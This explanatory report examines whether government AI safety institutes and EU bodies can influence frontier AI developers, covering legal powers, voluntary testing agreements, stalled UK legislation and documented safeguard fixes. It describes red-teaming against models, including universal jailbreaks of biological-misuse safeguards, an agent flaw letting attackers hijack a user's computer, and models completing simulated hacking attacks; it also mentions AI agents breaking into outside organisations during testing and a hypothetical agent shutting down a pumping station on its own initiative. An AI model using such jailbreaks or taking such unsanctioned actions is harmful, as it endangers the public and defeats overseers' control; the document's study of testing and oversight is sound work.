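# Whether AI safety institutes and EU-convened bodies have the authority to influence frontier AI developers

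## What are these bodies, and what would count as influence over a developer?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, and Japan, Canada, Singapore and South Korea followed. The European Union instead passed a law, the AI Act of 2024, and set up an AI Office inside the European Commission to supervise the companies that train general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It also convened several groups of experts, officials and company representatives around the office. All these bodies deal with the same few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the usual examples.

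Whether these bodies can influence a frontier developer depends on the body and on what counts as influence. Critics often claim that none of them can make a developer do anything it does not want to do, which may be true of some bodies and some definitions of influence but not others.

An institute's daily work is mostly technical. Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* lists three jobs: evaluating models, researching AI risk, and passing information between governments, companies and academics. Evaluation can mean running automated sets of questions, attacking a model's safeguards by hand (red-teaming), measuring how far a model helps a person do something harmful, or watching how it behaves when acting on its own as an agent. The institutes vary widely in size. The British one has about 100 staff and £360 million in public funding, while the American one will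 receive about $10 million this year, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

AI companies promised Britain access to their models before it had an AI safety institute. In June, Rishi Sunak (2023), then prime minister, announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. The access was meant for a government taskforce with £100 million to spend. In November, Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where he launched the AI Safety Institute to succeed the taskforce.

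In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that governments and companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release, and that the companies had agreed to deepen Britain's "privileged access". The chair's statement from that session, published as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is weaker. In it, ten governments, the EU and a group of companies recognised the importance of working together on testing before and after deployment, but no company committed to handing over a model. The difference soon mattered. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to pre-deployment testing, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to provide it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

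The British government did not present its AI Safety Institute as a regulator. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government's founding paper, says that the institute will not certify any system as safe and will not "hold responsibility for any release decisions". The trade body techUK (2024) concluded that the decision to release a model stays with the company that built it.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more detailed promises. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them all five of the developers named above, and others joined later. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, binds nobody in law. Each signatory undertook to

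- assess the risks of its frontier models across their life cycle, including before deployment;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and say how it would keep below them;
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds;
- publish a safety framework covering these points by the summit in France the following February.

Under the commitments, companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", so no institute gains a right to test anything. The commitments single out a company's "home government", defined as the government of the country where the company is headquartered, both for advice on thresholds and for information too sensitive to publish. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, that is the US government, not Britain's, even though Britain co-hosted the summit and secured the signatures.

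Some who welcomed the commitments saw them as a beginning. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

### The bodies and their parents

Both of the original institutes have since changed names, and the British one has moved to a different department. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, explains that ministers wanted it to concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up that department,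 and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* places it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), while PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes it as an independent division of the Commerce Department, NIST's parent.

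The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models "with systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary document that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act.

| Body | Founded | Parent or convenor | What it does |
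|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute | Cabinet Office | Tests and advises |
| CAISI (US), now CAISSI | 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute | NIST, Department of Commerce | Tests and advises |
| Institutes of Japan, Korea, Singapore and Canada | 2024; Singapore's is an older Digital Trust Centre with a new task | Japan: Council for Science, Technology and Innovation. Korea: Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Singapore: Digital Trust Centre. Canada: Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Test and advise |
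| AI Office (EU) | January 2024 | European Commission | Regulates; may also test |
| AI Board (EU) | Under the AI Act, 2024 | Representatives of the member states | Advises |
| Scientific Panel (EU) | Under the AI Act, 2024 | Independent experts, selected by the Commission | Advises; may send the AI Office a formal warning, a "qualified alert" |
| Advisory Forum (EU) | Under the AI Act, 2024 | Industry, academia and civil society, appointed by the Commission | Advises |
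| Signatory Taskforce (EU) | After the Code of July 2025 | Companies that signed the Code, with the AI Office | Advises |
| Drafting groups of the Code of Practice (EU) | September 2024, until July 2025 | AI Office | Advised, by drafting the Code |

Only the AI Office's row contains the word "regulates". Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, a survey from late 2024, also singled out the Office as both a safety institute and a regulator. But it doubted whether the Office's safety unit would have the staff and money to test models as the British and American institutes do.

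### Access, authority and influence

Arguments about these bodies often treat three different things as one.

Access means that a body is allowed to examine a model, and it comes in degrees. A tester may send questions to the finished model through an ordinary software interface, get a version from before the developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests, or examine the model's internal workings. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, warned that the interface access companies had volunteered might not be enough for a thorough evaluation. Pre-deployment access, which is given before the developer releases the model, leaves time to fix problems the testers find.

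A body has formal authority over a developer if the law lets it require something of the developer and punish refusal. It has influence if the developer acts differently than it would have without the body.

Authority, access and influence can each exist without the others. AISI tests models under voluntary agreements, so it has access without authority. A regulator may have a power and never use it, or may use it to collect documents without changing what a company does. A company may also write a safety policy because of a summit, even though no official has had access to its models. In October 2026, Britain's AI minister announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. That is evidence of access, but it doesn't show whether Google changed anything as a result.

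One can distinguish influence from mere contact in any episode by asking whether the developer acted differently, whether it would have done so anyway, and whether the body could have required the change.

In an invented case, a developer called Alder plans to release a model on 1 June and gives a government institute access to it for the last two weeks of May. The testers find a phrasing that gets the model to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, and it works in eight attempts out of ten. Alder releases the model on 10 June with a new filter, and the phrasing now works in one attempt out of fifty.

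Alder did act differently. It shipped nine days late, with a filter that the borrowed version lacked. Finding out whether it would have done so anyway requires internal papers that outsiders rarely see. Suppose Alder's own staff had found the same phrasing in April and scheduled the filter for an update in July. Then the institute did not cause the filter but did bring it forward to launch, which is a real but modest influence. If Alder had instead planned in April to have the filter ready for launch, and its engineers had run late, the institute changed nothing, though the public account of test, finding and fix would be the same. The institute could not insist on changes. If Alder had gone ahead on 1 June, the testers could have published their finding or gone to a minister, but they had no power to issue orders or fines.

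It is hard to tell whether an institute has changed what a developer does. The institute wants to show that its work matters, and the company gains by appearing to listen, so their joint account of a successful test deserves some caution. Better evidence would be a change that delayed the developer's work or reduced its revenue, or the discovery of a flaw that its own tests had missed. Influence can also be underestimated, because a developer that expects an inspection may fix its model beforehand, and the inspection will then seem to have achieved nothing.

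The Seoul commitments show why it matters whether a developer would have acted anyway. All sixteen signatories promised to publish a safety framework, but OpenAI had adopted its own the year before, as its Anna Makanju pointed out when she welcomed the commitments in the British government's press release. The commitments therefore cannot be the reason OpenAI had a framework, though they may have affected what went into later versions or how hard the framework was to abandon.

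### The claim and its rivals

People who say that these bodies have no power over developers can accept that companies have given early access, repaired safeguards and published frameworks. They can still argue that each step was the company's choice and that the company could reverse it. On this argument, an institute has influence only while the developer's interests align with its aims, so it has none when a company wants to release something dangerous, which is the case governments created the institutes to handle.

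Anthropic decided on its own not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. In April 2026, Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argued that no regulator could have demanded this restraint and that no government "could have stopped the company if it had chosen otherwise". That claim is about governments in general, and it predates August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. The article anticipated this change, but objected that the Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks without the law or the guidance specifying by how much, so the company still decides what level of risk is acceptable.

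Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made a narrower form of the claim in October 2026, about a single UK government announcement. She said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that the government's latest security plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

People inside the institutes counter that expertise influences developers without compulsion. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told the New York Times that his group shares its findings with the companies, which then try to fix the problem and report back. "They actually strengthen their system with us," he said. On this view, developers want to know how their safeguards fail, and a government team can tell them things their own staff cannot. The British government similarly argued in the founding paper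 that some national-security tests need very sensitive knowledge and that only governments can run them. Kore and Dhawan add that institutes can work closely with developers because they do not enforce anything. If that is right, a power to punish might make developers less candid with an institute and so weaken its influence. Davies, however, is assessing his own team's work, and he is describing developers that want help.

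Others think the claim was true of the voluntary institutes but is out of date for Europe, because EU law already provides hard power. *AI Safety Institutes* sets the AI Office apart from its counterparts because it can request information from providers, apply sanctions, and rely on legally guaranteed access to models, which other countries' institutes may lack. The paper was written two years before the Commission could use those powers against a general-purpose model, so it could describe only the statute. Just Security's complaint about the missing standard of risk reduction is a natural reply to this view, since a regulator can compel a company to answer questions and still have no agreed measure of whether the answers are good enough.

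The remaining view is that the US government holds the power that matters, whatever the institutes' expertise or the EU's statutes. The best evidence for it is reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* goes further, saying that the Trump administration had blocked testers outside the US. The two accounts do not settle whether the companies were free to refuse. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, came close to this view when he announced the new round of testing. He said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

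Some doubt even this view. Just Security described the US government in April as dependent on Anthropic, a company it was openly at odds with, and as having declined to regulate the labs it needed.

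## What can an AI safety institute require of a developer?

No AI safety institute can legally require a frontier developer to do anything. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) counts eight national institutes and describes Britain's AISI as the only well-resourced one. Yet even AISI tests unreleased models only with their developers' permission. British ministers promised in 2024 to put binding duties on those developers, but more than two years later Parliament has not passed any into law.

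### A research team inside government

AISI has no legal existence apart from its government department. Parliament has never passed an act creating it or giving it powers, so in law its staff are civil servants doing research for a minister. The web page hosting *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) describes AISI as "a research organisation within" the science and technology department, although it had moved to the Cabinet Office by then.

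Ministers can give the AI Security Institute orders, but neither they nor the institute can order a company to cooperate. In February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle said he had "instructed" the institute to test AI models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). The institute can test an open model without anyone's help, because anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls. The institute can test the version on sale to the public, but it needs the developer's consent to see the model earlier or in more depth. The institute's first published technical results, which its *Fourth progress report* announced in May 2024, came from models that were already publicly available.

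Parliament has less control over the institute than ministers do. The House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked in July for a meeting with AISI. In September it wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that nobody had confirmed the request for almost two months.

AISI has grown quickly and now has about 100 staff. In May 2024 it had just over 30 technical researchers, by its own count. Staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year, The New York Times reported, and many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join.

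The American institute receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). AISI's budget is therefore roughly $80 million (£60 million) a year, so the £360 million of public backing must cover several years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a package of AI spending in October 2026. The institute's share was £120 million, about two years' spending at the current rate, according to Ingham's *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (2026). The money will pay for more thorough tests, but it doesn't oblige any company to submit a model.

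### What developers agree to

AISI gets its early access through voluntary agreements with individual companies. Few of the detailed terms are public, so outsiders infer most of them from how the institute works and from what ministers and evaluators say.

Early access to models is the main thing companies give AISI. The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it in April 2026, and that AISI released its findings six days later. ITPro reported that by October AISI had regained pre-release access to major American models, which it had lost earlier in the autumn. No British law requires developers to give AISI time to test a model, or sets how much time it must have.

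An agreement also has to specify which version of the model the testers get. To learn how easily the safeguards fail, they need the product as customers will use it. Xander Davies's red team tested OpenAI's newest chatbot this way and took about six hours to get hacking tips from it. Testers need a version with the safeguards switched off if they want to learn what the model could do for someone who had already got past them. For a closed model, only the developer can supply that version.

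Developers do not tell AISI's researchers how the leading models are trained, according to The New York Times. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, a study of AI evaluation, explains that without knowing what is in the training data, an evaluator can hardly judge whether a model has unforeseen dangerous abilities, or whether its developer could have prevented them earlier. For example, when a model answers a question about a pathogen badly, a list of its training data would help testers tell whether it lacks the knowledge or they failed to draw it out. Many of the evaluators interviewed for the study thought that current testing practices served companies better than they served the public or regulators.

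Confidentiality limits what the institute can do with its findings. Kyle said in Munich that Britain could not discuss its test results publicly but would share them with allies. AISI publishes research, but it sends much of its work only to certain government agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy is justified, because the developer is handing over an unreleased product and a published attack can help attackers. But secrecy weakens the one sanction an advisory body would normally have, which is to tell the public. If an agreement gives the developer a say over publication, AISI would have to break that agreement to publish against the developer's wishes, and it would probably lose access to the next model.

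The government also wants other things from the companies its institute tests. On the day it renamed AISI, it announced a separate agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research, and it hoped to sign similar ones with other leading developers, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. This gives ministers commercial reasons to avoid a quarrel, though it doesn't show that AISI goes easy on anyone. *AI Safety Institutes* notes that some analysts have seen the early institutes' closeness to industry as a risk to their impartiality. AISI has taken some precautions, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining.

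If a developer refuses a test or ignores a finding, AISI has no legal remedy. It cannot compel access, delay a release or impose a fine. It can take its concerns to the prime minister, and did so publicly in November 2026.

AISI's directors told Andy Burnham in a letter that there was "no reliable evidence" current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and quoted it to a parliamentary committee. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier.

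The institute clearly had the prime minister's attention and, through him, the companies' attention, but he still only made a request of them. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered AISI's expertise to help with independent evaluation of their models.

### The law that has not come

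The Conservative government that founded the institute had no immediate plans for binding AI legislation. It left AI to existing regulators, who were to apply five general principles in their own sectors, as the law firm Bird & Bird's *What is the impact of the new "AI Opportunities Action Plan"* explains. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election committed the party to binding regulation of powerful AI models, and the King's Speech, in which a government sets out its planned laws, confirmed that Labour would seek to legislate. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) welcomed this and asked for a bill "as soon as is practicable".

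Answers in Parliament show that the government became less committed to its promised legislation during 2025. In March an MP asked whether the institute might receive regulatory powers, including enforcement. Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, replied that the government was "clear in its ambition to bring forward legislation" on the most powerful systems (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). When asked a similar question about statutory powers in July, she did not mention a bill and said that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

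Under regulation at the point of use, a health regulator oversees AI in hospitals and a financial regulator oversees AI in banks. Data protection, equality and competition law also apply, whatever the technology. Evidence to a UK parliamentary committee described AISI as complementing this system by giving government a deeper understanding of the models. The approach suits a tool that sorts job applications or reads scans, but it gives no regulator the job of checking a frontier model before release, when the model does not yet have a specific use.

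Clark's "most" left room for an exception, and the government had not formally dropped its bill. In August 2025 it was still preparing to consult on one (MLex, *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says*, 2025). But when a member of the House of Lords asked in October whether AISI would gain binding functions, the minister acknowledged that the most advanced systems posed distinct risks, then pointed back to existing regulators (Lloyd, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). By December the institute's role was to "build an evidence base" (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In May 2026 Kanishka Narayan, by then answering for AI policy in the Commons, listed three things the government was relying on to see that AI was developed responsibly: AISI, a private industry of AI auditors, and regulation at the point of use (Westminster Brief).

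Pressure for a law grew in the second half of 2026. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a regulator that could compel access to models and said AISI's testing was not linked to any regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

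Narayan did not propose such a bill when he responded to the year's incidents in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. By then, AI agents had broken into outside organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face, during testing. He said, "We will legislate wherever necessary," and, according to Tech.eu, told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. The Seoul commitments of 2024 already contained much the same promise, and Narayan announced no penalty for breaking it.

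The speech's legal proposals were tentative. According to WAM's news report *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government was "examining stronger legal protections". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the plans contained no new power, timetable or duty on developers. She pointed out that protections would be "considered", a stronger bill "explored" and the reporting of near misses "looked at". She told ITPro that even a duty to report incidents might apply only to the operators of essential services that suffered them. She was right about the speech, but the government went further a week later.

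### A power to ask questions after an accident

On 19 October the UK government tabled an amendment on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and IT contractors. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face larger fines for lax security. The amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent similar ones, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

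Commentators disagree about how far the bill reaches. Smith (2026) reads it broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article on the website UnHerd. She says the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that did not comply. On her reading, a developer could count as a critical supplier, and so come under the bill, if an energy company or a data centre used its model.

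In *Cyber security*, written after MPs debated the bill in late November, Miller reads it more narrowly. He describes a clause that lets the government gather information once a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent has caused an incident. Asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to the MP with one. Reporting near misses would remain voluntary. Miller has some reason to stress the bill's gaps, since he works for a firm that monitors AI agents and wants the bill to go further. Smith's worry about British access to foreign models is a reason for him to emphasize how much the bill covers.

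Telecompaper's summary fits Miller's version better. But according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the government has proposed 64 amendments to the bill, including a regime for high-risk technology suppliers. Powers over suppliers could reach further than a clause about incidents. Much will also depend on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers write later under an act. The government has said it will consult industry on these rules.

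Suppose that an AI agent managing a water company's network shuts down a pumping station on its own initiative. On Miller's reading, the government could investigate after customers had lost water, whereas on Smith's it could have required the developer to test the model beforehand. Even on Smith's reading, the government would have this power over the developer only if an essential service used the model, and AISI itself would not have it. Lord Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, proposed separate amendments on statutory powers for AISI.

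None of this was law by the end of November. The Prime Minister's Office said on the 30th that the government "will pass" the bill and would table a further amendment.

### The other institutes and their network

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American companies, though Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. Other countries' institutes therefore deal mostly with foreign companies, and none of them can require anything of those companies. *AI Safety Institutes* lists the lack of regulatory powers among the defining features of the first group of institutes, along with being part of government and having a mandate for the safety of advanced AI.

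South Korea comes closest to an exception. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute by name, so a minister could not remove that legal basis by reorganising a department. The act also places some duties on companies, including a requirement that certain foreign companies without a Korean office appoint a local representative. But the science ministry holds the powers to investigate and issue orders, while the institute only supplies research and expertise. The largest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is negligible for a company that spends billions on computing.

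The remaining institutes have weaker legal backing. Japan's institute operates alongside a 2025 AI law that asks companies to cooperate but contains no fines. Singapore's can develop tests but cannot order a company to take them. In Canada, the bill that would have regulated high-impact AI systems lapsed in January 2025.

These bodies cooperate through an international network, which the United States launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with eight other countries and the EU. Its members compare methods so that their results are roughly comparable. In their first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same evaluations on Meta's Llama 3.1, which they could test without Meta's permission because anyone could download it. They found that small differences in how a team sets up a test can change the score.

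AISI has contributed a good deal to these shared methods. It released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and agreed a partnership with the Canadian institute in 2024. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own centre the following year. Shared methods can make a warning harder for a developer to dismiss, because several governments may reach the same result. They can also spare a small institute from building every test itself.

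The network cannot give its members a power that none of its institutes has. It rests on statements of shared intent, and no treaty obliges a company to open its models to all the members. If a developer gives AISI an unreleased model in confidence, the Japanese or Canadian testers gain no right to examine it. The EU's AI Office does have legal powers, but they come from the AI Act and do not extend beyond the EU's own regulators.

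Burnham now wants the G20 group of large economies to agree, during Britain's presidency in 2027, on common guardrails that include independent checks on how developers manage risk. AISI is to publish proposed international standards for the group to discuss. Developers could adopt the standards voluntarily, but would have to follow them only where a government had made them law.

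## Do developers change their models because of what the institutes find?

Developers do change their safeguards because of what AISI and CAISI find. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described such changes, including a redesign of Anthropic's defences. There is much less evidence that an institute has affected whether or when a developer releases a model. Both companies halted some of their work in 2026, and OpenAI scrapped a release, but the reasons given publicly were mostly accidents and the companies' own tests.

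### From a test result to a fix

Developers usually protect a model with several layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests and run separate programs, called classifiers or monitors, that check conversations and block harmful ones. They may also ban users who keep making such requests. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request.

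OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest account of how a test leads to a fix. From May to August 2025, AISI tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse in a repeating cycle:

1. **Access.** OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and its internal guidance on biological misuse. It also switched off parts of the defences so that testers could examine the others separately.
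2. **Testing.** A team of biosecurity specialists and experts in attacking AI systems looked for universal jailbreaks.
3. **Private report.** AISI described each flaw to OpenAI in detail. It sent more than a dozen such reports, and the two teams met about once a week.
4. **Fix.** OpenAI assessed the reports and chose its response. It changed the product in some cases and the way it enforced its policies in others, and it also gave some classifiers more training.
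5. **Retest.** AISI attacked the strengthened system, and the cycle started again.

OpenAI decided what AISI could see and what to do about each report. It released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August while the testing was going on, and it says it deliberately did not tie the work to any one launch. Products therefore did not have to pass the tests before release.

AISI had much better access than a real attacker would, which saved it time. Anthropic was similarly open with both institutes. According to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), it gave them models with every level of protection from none to full, and documents describing how its defences worked and their known weaknesses. The teams were in touch every day during critical phases.

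### The joint tests of 2024

No one has reported a fix resulting from the institutes' first well-documented pre-release tests. In autumn 2024, the British institute and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. Both developers gave the testers temporary access and received their findings before release.

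Most of the results for Claude were unremarkable. It solved 32.5% of the 40 public cybersecurity challenges the American testers set, slightly fewer than the best comparison model, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. On the British institute's apprentice-level tasks, it scored 36%, slightly better than its rivals' 29%.

The results on safeguards were worse for Anthropic. The American testers used publicly available jailbreaks and in most cases defeated the version of the safeguards they were given. The British testers could also routinely get past it. NIST said this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems and did not mention any fix. Anthropic may have fixed something privately, or it may have decided that a model no more dangerous than its competitors' models did not need stronger safeguards.

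The institutes tested o1's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and software development, but not its safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 was roughly level with existing models, though it solved three cryptography challenges that no comparison model had solved. The version the institutes received had trouble using software tools, so the testers adapted their set-up to help it. They warned that a better-tuned version might score higher.

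Most of the documented changes came from tests of safeguards, which find specific flaws that a developer can fix. Tests of a model's abilities find little to fix. Governments can use them to anticipate what AI will be able to do, but they change what the developer does only if the results persuade the company to delay the model, restrict it or protect it better.

### What the institutes found in 2025

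OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts on the same day, 12 September 2025.

CAISI's clearest success concerned ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI to look for security flaws in it and found two new ones. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated its user on other websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but after more work it built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. CAISI had seen the product early but did this testing on the released version, so customers were apparently already using it.

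OpenAI's own testing had missed a flaw that let strangers impersonate its customers. CAISI found the flaw, and OpenAI fixed it because of CAISI's report. CAISI had no power to demand a fix, but it did not need that power in this case, because any company would want to fix such a flaw, whoever reported it.

AISI's work on biological misuse is harder to assess because OpenAI was doing so much else at the time. By the end of the cycle, developing a universal jailbreak that beat the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished. OpenAI reports that AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. But OpenAI also reports more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns, and it worked with other outside testers. It adds that some of the failures AISI found would have been much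 harder to discover without AISI's access. Fixing those failures may have made less practical difference than you would expect from the number of reports.

Anthropic gives fewer numbers but describes a larger change. Both institutes tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks, before and after it released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found several types of weakness. Anthropic patched some and improved its detection of others. One universal jailbreak exposed a whole class of weakness, and Anthropic says it "fundamentally" restructured its safeguards rather than fixing only that flaw.

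The redesign is the best evidence that an institute has influenced a developer. It presumably took far more engineering work than a patch, and the government testers had found something that the company's defences did not catch. Anthropic does not say how long the redesign took or whether it delayed a product. The company had its own reasons to act, since it had built the classifiers to stop jailbreaks and was already inviting the public to report flaws through bug bounty programmes. It might eventually have learned of the weakness through those programmes, though it says that specialist teams can find complex attacks that need deep technical knowledge.

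NIST credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to the two companies' posts for the details. AISI also welcomed the posts and linked to them. The four organisations' accounts therefore agree, but only the two companies describe the fixes themselves, and each describes its own. The companies admit to embarrassing flaws, which makes their accounts more credible. Neither lists any findings that it chose not to act on.

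Developers respond in much the same way to testers without government backing. SecureBio, a private biosecurity group, received GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the separate filters switched off, an early version of the model had rarely refused one type of dangerous request. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request in the test. SecureBio sent its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Versions with all safeguards on had refused these requests throughout, so the change strengthened one safeguard in a set that was already blocking them.

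SecureBio's experience suggests that developers listen to useful findings whether or not the tester is part of a government. Government testers may still find things that a private group cannot.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The most widely quoted evidence that safeguards are improving comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on two years of tests. AISI took two leading systems released six months apart and measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak that would get each one to answer requests related to biological weapons and similar misuse. The expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the second.

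Ministers presented this as a sign of general progress. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time needed had risen "between model generations", a roughly 40-fold improvement. The arithmetic is right, but the figure compares only two systems, in one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. AISI does not name the systems or say that the same company made both.

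The comparison also doesn't show that AISI caused the improvement. AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of defence at several companies, including OpenAI's new training methods and Anthropic's classifiers, and to greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks. AISI took part in those efforts, so it probably contributed to the improvement, but nobody can say how much.

Its other results make a large effect on the whole industry less likely. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Some recent models could be broken with basic, widely available techniques, while others took hours, and a model that was hard to break on biology was often much easier to break on other subjects. More capable models were hardly any more resistant to attack. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance, differences in ability accounted for only about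 10% of the variation in resistance.

AISI concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money its developer puts into them, and on which systems the developer chooses to protect. This casts doubt on whether the institute can change a reluctant company's behaviour. So far, the weakest safeguards have improved much less than the strongest, whereas they should be catching up if the institute's findings influenced every developer equally.

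Whatever an institute finds, a developer cannot fix or recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Users can also easily remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any added filters. According to AISI, recent open models do about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Better safeguards on the leading closed models can therefore delay the misuse of a new ability but probably not prevent it. AISI argues that the delay is still useful because it gives governments and businesses time to prepare.

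### When the danger is the model's ability

A developer can often patch a jailbreak that an institute finds. But if the institute finds that a model is very good at hacking, the developer must rely on its safeguards, limit who can use the model or withhold it.

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 73% of a set of expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. AISI also gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say how the model would do against a well-protected target.

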